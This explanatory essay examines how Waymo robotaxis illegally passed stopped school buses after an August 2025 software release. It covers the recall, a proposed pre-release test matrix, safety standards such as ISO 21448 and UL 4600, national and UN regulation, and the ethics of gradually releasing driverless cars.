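NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to review video from its own buses. The video showed many more violations, none of which the district's drivers had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

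| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release that it later blames |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix in stages |
| 20 November | Austin has counted 19 violations and asks Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours |
| Early December | Waymo tests two cars with seven school buses in a district car park |
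| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. An older feature made its cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Neither part was broken, and the older feature had not caused this problem before the update.

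Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, which weakens this evidence against the fix. The violations after the four-hour car park test are much stronger evidence. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that there were another two or three, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

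NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new query covers 2,895 vehicles. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The fix clearly did not end the violations, but they could have become less frequent and still have mostly happened after it, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before.

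Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That would be an improvement, although schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a record of the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, while the Atlanta reports depend on people seeing the cars.

Waymo's cars may have been worse than human drivers at obeying school bus laws. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with a violation rate of roughly 1% among human drivers, which makes Waymo look more than ten times worse. But a robotaxi probably drives about six times as many miles as a private car, so Waymo's rate per mile may be closer to twice the human rate. Neither comparison supports Waymo's suggestion that its good record elsewhere justifies asking for patience.

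### A test that could have caught the problem

The incidents suggest six things that a test before release should have varied.

| What to vary | Values to try | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The car's approach | From behind, oncoming, from a side street, from a driveway | The Atlanta car came from the side |
| View of the bus's signals | Clear, partly hidden, hidden | Waymo said the Atlanta signals were not visible |
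| Who is in the way | Nobody, the bus, the car | The recalled software drove on to avoid blocking the bus |
| Length of the stop | 5, 15, 30, 60 or 180 seconds | Some cars stopped and then set off again |
| Other traffic | All wait, one passes, several pass | Four vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January before the Waymo car did |
| Remote agent's answer | Right, wrong, none | The agent gave the wrong answer that day |

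These values give 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3, or 1,620 runs. At three minutes each, that is 81 hours of simulated driving, which 100 computers could finish in under an hour. The hard part was realising, before the incidents, that a stopped car's software might classify the car as being in the bus's way, not finding the computing power to test it.

The car should pass the test only if it stops in time and stays stopped until the lights are off and the stop arms are in. None of the incidents covered by the recall involved a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed the faulty software. A test that ended when the car first stopped would also have missed the problem, as it would have in the Cruise crash.

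Waymo would also have had to repeat the test for every release, because good results in July would not have shown how the August software behaved around school buses, even though Waymo's engineers had not set out to change that behavior.

Waymo says it validated the fix successfully before installing it. It has not published the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they were too few, too easy or aimed at the wrong cause. There are signs that they were aimed at the wrong cause. The recall report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then drove on, but the district's transport director said that some did not stop at all, and Koopman says the same of many of the videos. On 12 January, the car started moving again because the remote agent gave it a wrong answer. A car could pass every test built around one cause while the other causes remained.

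The car park session had the same weakness. Waymo described it as a way to help its software learn various patterns of lights, and seven buses from different manufacturers could do that. But a car park has no junctions, impatient drivers or buses blocking driveways. By the 3/n rule, even 100 encounters without a failure would have left a failure rate of up to 3% plausible.

### How standards judge the evidence

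Engineers have long had standards for hazards caused by broken parts and software errors. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has failed, as in the school bus problem. These hazards arise because the vehicle's design is inadequate for some situation or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways.

The standard divides situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the known dangers by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates. They look for unknown dangers through analysis, varied tests and road driving. They can't prove that they have found them all, but they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

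ISO 34502, from the same year, gives a method for building scenarios for automated driving on motorways. It sorts dangers into those that affect what the car perceives, those that come from other traffic, and those that affect control of the vehicle, such as a gust of wind. It limits the tests to reasonably foreseeable situations in which a competent and careful driver could prevent a crash.

UN Regulation 157 shows how engineers can model that driver numerically. In its model for cut-ins, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 to start braking, and 0.6 more to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. If a car cuts in at a steady speed 20 km/h slower, this driver needs a gap of about ten metres to avoid hitting it. An automated car therefore fails if it hits a car that cut in 15 metres ahead, but a crash after a cut-in at five metres may count as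 unavoidable. The model is useful for cut-ins but doesn't help with school buses, where the difficulty is knowing and applying the rule.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that also covers machines other than cars, asks for a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. Koopman led the work on its first draft. A safety case for school buses might be built like this:

1. The claim is that the car stays stopped for a loading bus at least as reliably as a careful driver.
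2. The argument is that it recognises the bus and its signals, gives them priority over other goals, and waits safely when it is unsure.
3. The evidence is simulation, track tests and road data for each of those steps.
4. The assumptions include that no later software change affects them.
5. A measure taken in service, such as illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with loading buses, shows whether the claim remains true.

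The August update broke the fourth item, and the violations should have shown up in the fifth. The company has to revise a safety case written this way when such evidence arrives, whereas a certificate for passing a test in July would still look valid. The weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it, and a well-written argument can hide the fact that a hazard was left out. To limit this risk, UL 4600 lists topics that the developer must address and requires an independent assessment.

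Koopman thinks the school bus violations amount to a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. That is fair as a judgment of the claim that Waymo's validation process keeps known problems from coming back, but it seems too strong as a judgment of the company's crash record, which the violations do not change.

### What regulators require before release

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their simulators and other test tools are credible, and keep reporting on performance after release. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

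The UN rules on automated driving systems rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance figure. This approach suits machines that keep changing, but it depends heavily on the skill of whoever reviews the safety case. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the beginning of a framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

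National rules differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company must agree before release.

| Place | What a company needs before release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules | A safety case, an audited safety management system, and simulation, track and road tests | Adopted in June 2026; UN News expected them to take effect about a month later |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation, based on safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | Parliament passed the law in 2024; in 2025 the government set a target of late 2027 for the full scheme, with pilots from spring 2026 |
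| European Union | Type approval, including an audit and scenario tests | In force since 2022, initially for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year |
| California | Separate state permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, plus a permit to carry passengers | Permits in use; in 2025 the state proposed adding a safety case and minimum test mileages |
| China | Government approval through pilot schemes on specified roads | Pilots began under a 2023 notice; the first two Level 3 cars received approval in December 2025 |
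| US federal government | No approval of driving ability; the maker certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Self-certification, with recalls if NHTSA finds a safety defect |

The UN adopted two versions of its rules because countries belong to different treaties. Under one treaty, whose members include the UK, Japan and the EU, an authority tests and approves vehicles, and other members recognise the approval. The United States and China belong only to the other treaty, under which each country decides how to put the rules into its own law. American support for the UN rules therefore does not mean that Waymo will need federal approval for its next release.

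The British standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. It would also clearly require stopping for school buses, because a careful and competent driver does so. Koopman would apply such a standard to each situation separately, so that a company could not offset a failure around school buses with a good record at junctions. The EU's rules suggest an overall figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate that rate from driving data alone, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death, so in practice it has to rely on scenario tests and argument.

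Koopman also wants a federal test of how automated cars respond to school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. The test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car that had passed later broke the same rules in traffic. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe.

### Gradual release and consent

Since no list of tests can be complete, many engineers argue that companies must release a machine gradually and watch it closely. A company might start with a few cars in one district, add more if nothing goes wrong, and return to the previous software if something does. Some hazards will appear only in real traffic, and it is better for 20 cars than for 3,000 to encounter them.

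A small release can miss a serious fault. Austin counted about 1.5 violations a week among roughly 200 cars. If each car drove 1,300 miles a week, that is about one violation per 175,000 miles. At that rate, a trial with 20 cars would have had about a 45% chance of producing at least one violation in four weeks. It would have had to run for 20 weeks to raise that chance to 95%.

Somebody also has to notice the fault and act on it. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, but took eight weeks to get the fix to every car. All 12 citations that the company links to the fault fell within those eight weeks. Monitoring therefore helped Waymo find the problem, but did little to protect children while engineers worked on it.

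The case against gradual release is that it tests machines on people who have not agreed to take part. Unlike a passenger who chooses to ride in a robotaxi, a child crossing in front of a school bus has not agreed to the risk. Koopman writes that Waymo likes the odds, "but it is not their gamble to make".

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo refused to stop driving during school bus hours. The company told NHTSA that its cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions while they were passing buses. It also told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, withdrawing them for eight hours a day could lead to more injuries overall, because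 people would travel in cars with human drivers instead.

That argument gives some reason not to ban gradual release altogether. Nobody asks the public for consent before a 17-year-old starts to drive, and the first months of human driving are dangerous too. A rule requiring every hazard to be known in advance would keep all automated vehicles off the road, including those that would save lives.

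That argument is much less persuasive once a company knows about a specific fault, because it can then protect people without withdrawing its whole service. Koopman suggests keeping cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or putting safety drivers in cars that operate near them. The district already had an app that tracked its buses. Waymo would have lost rides under some of these measures, but it could have kept most of its service running while it worked on the fix.

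The people exposed to the risk in Austin had little say. Texas has barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so the school district could ask Waymo to stop but could not require it to. Koopman proposes something like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating in the situations where they occurred. A company could still release its cars gradually, but a regulator would decide when a known fault was serious enough to keep those cars away from school buses.
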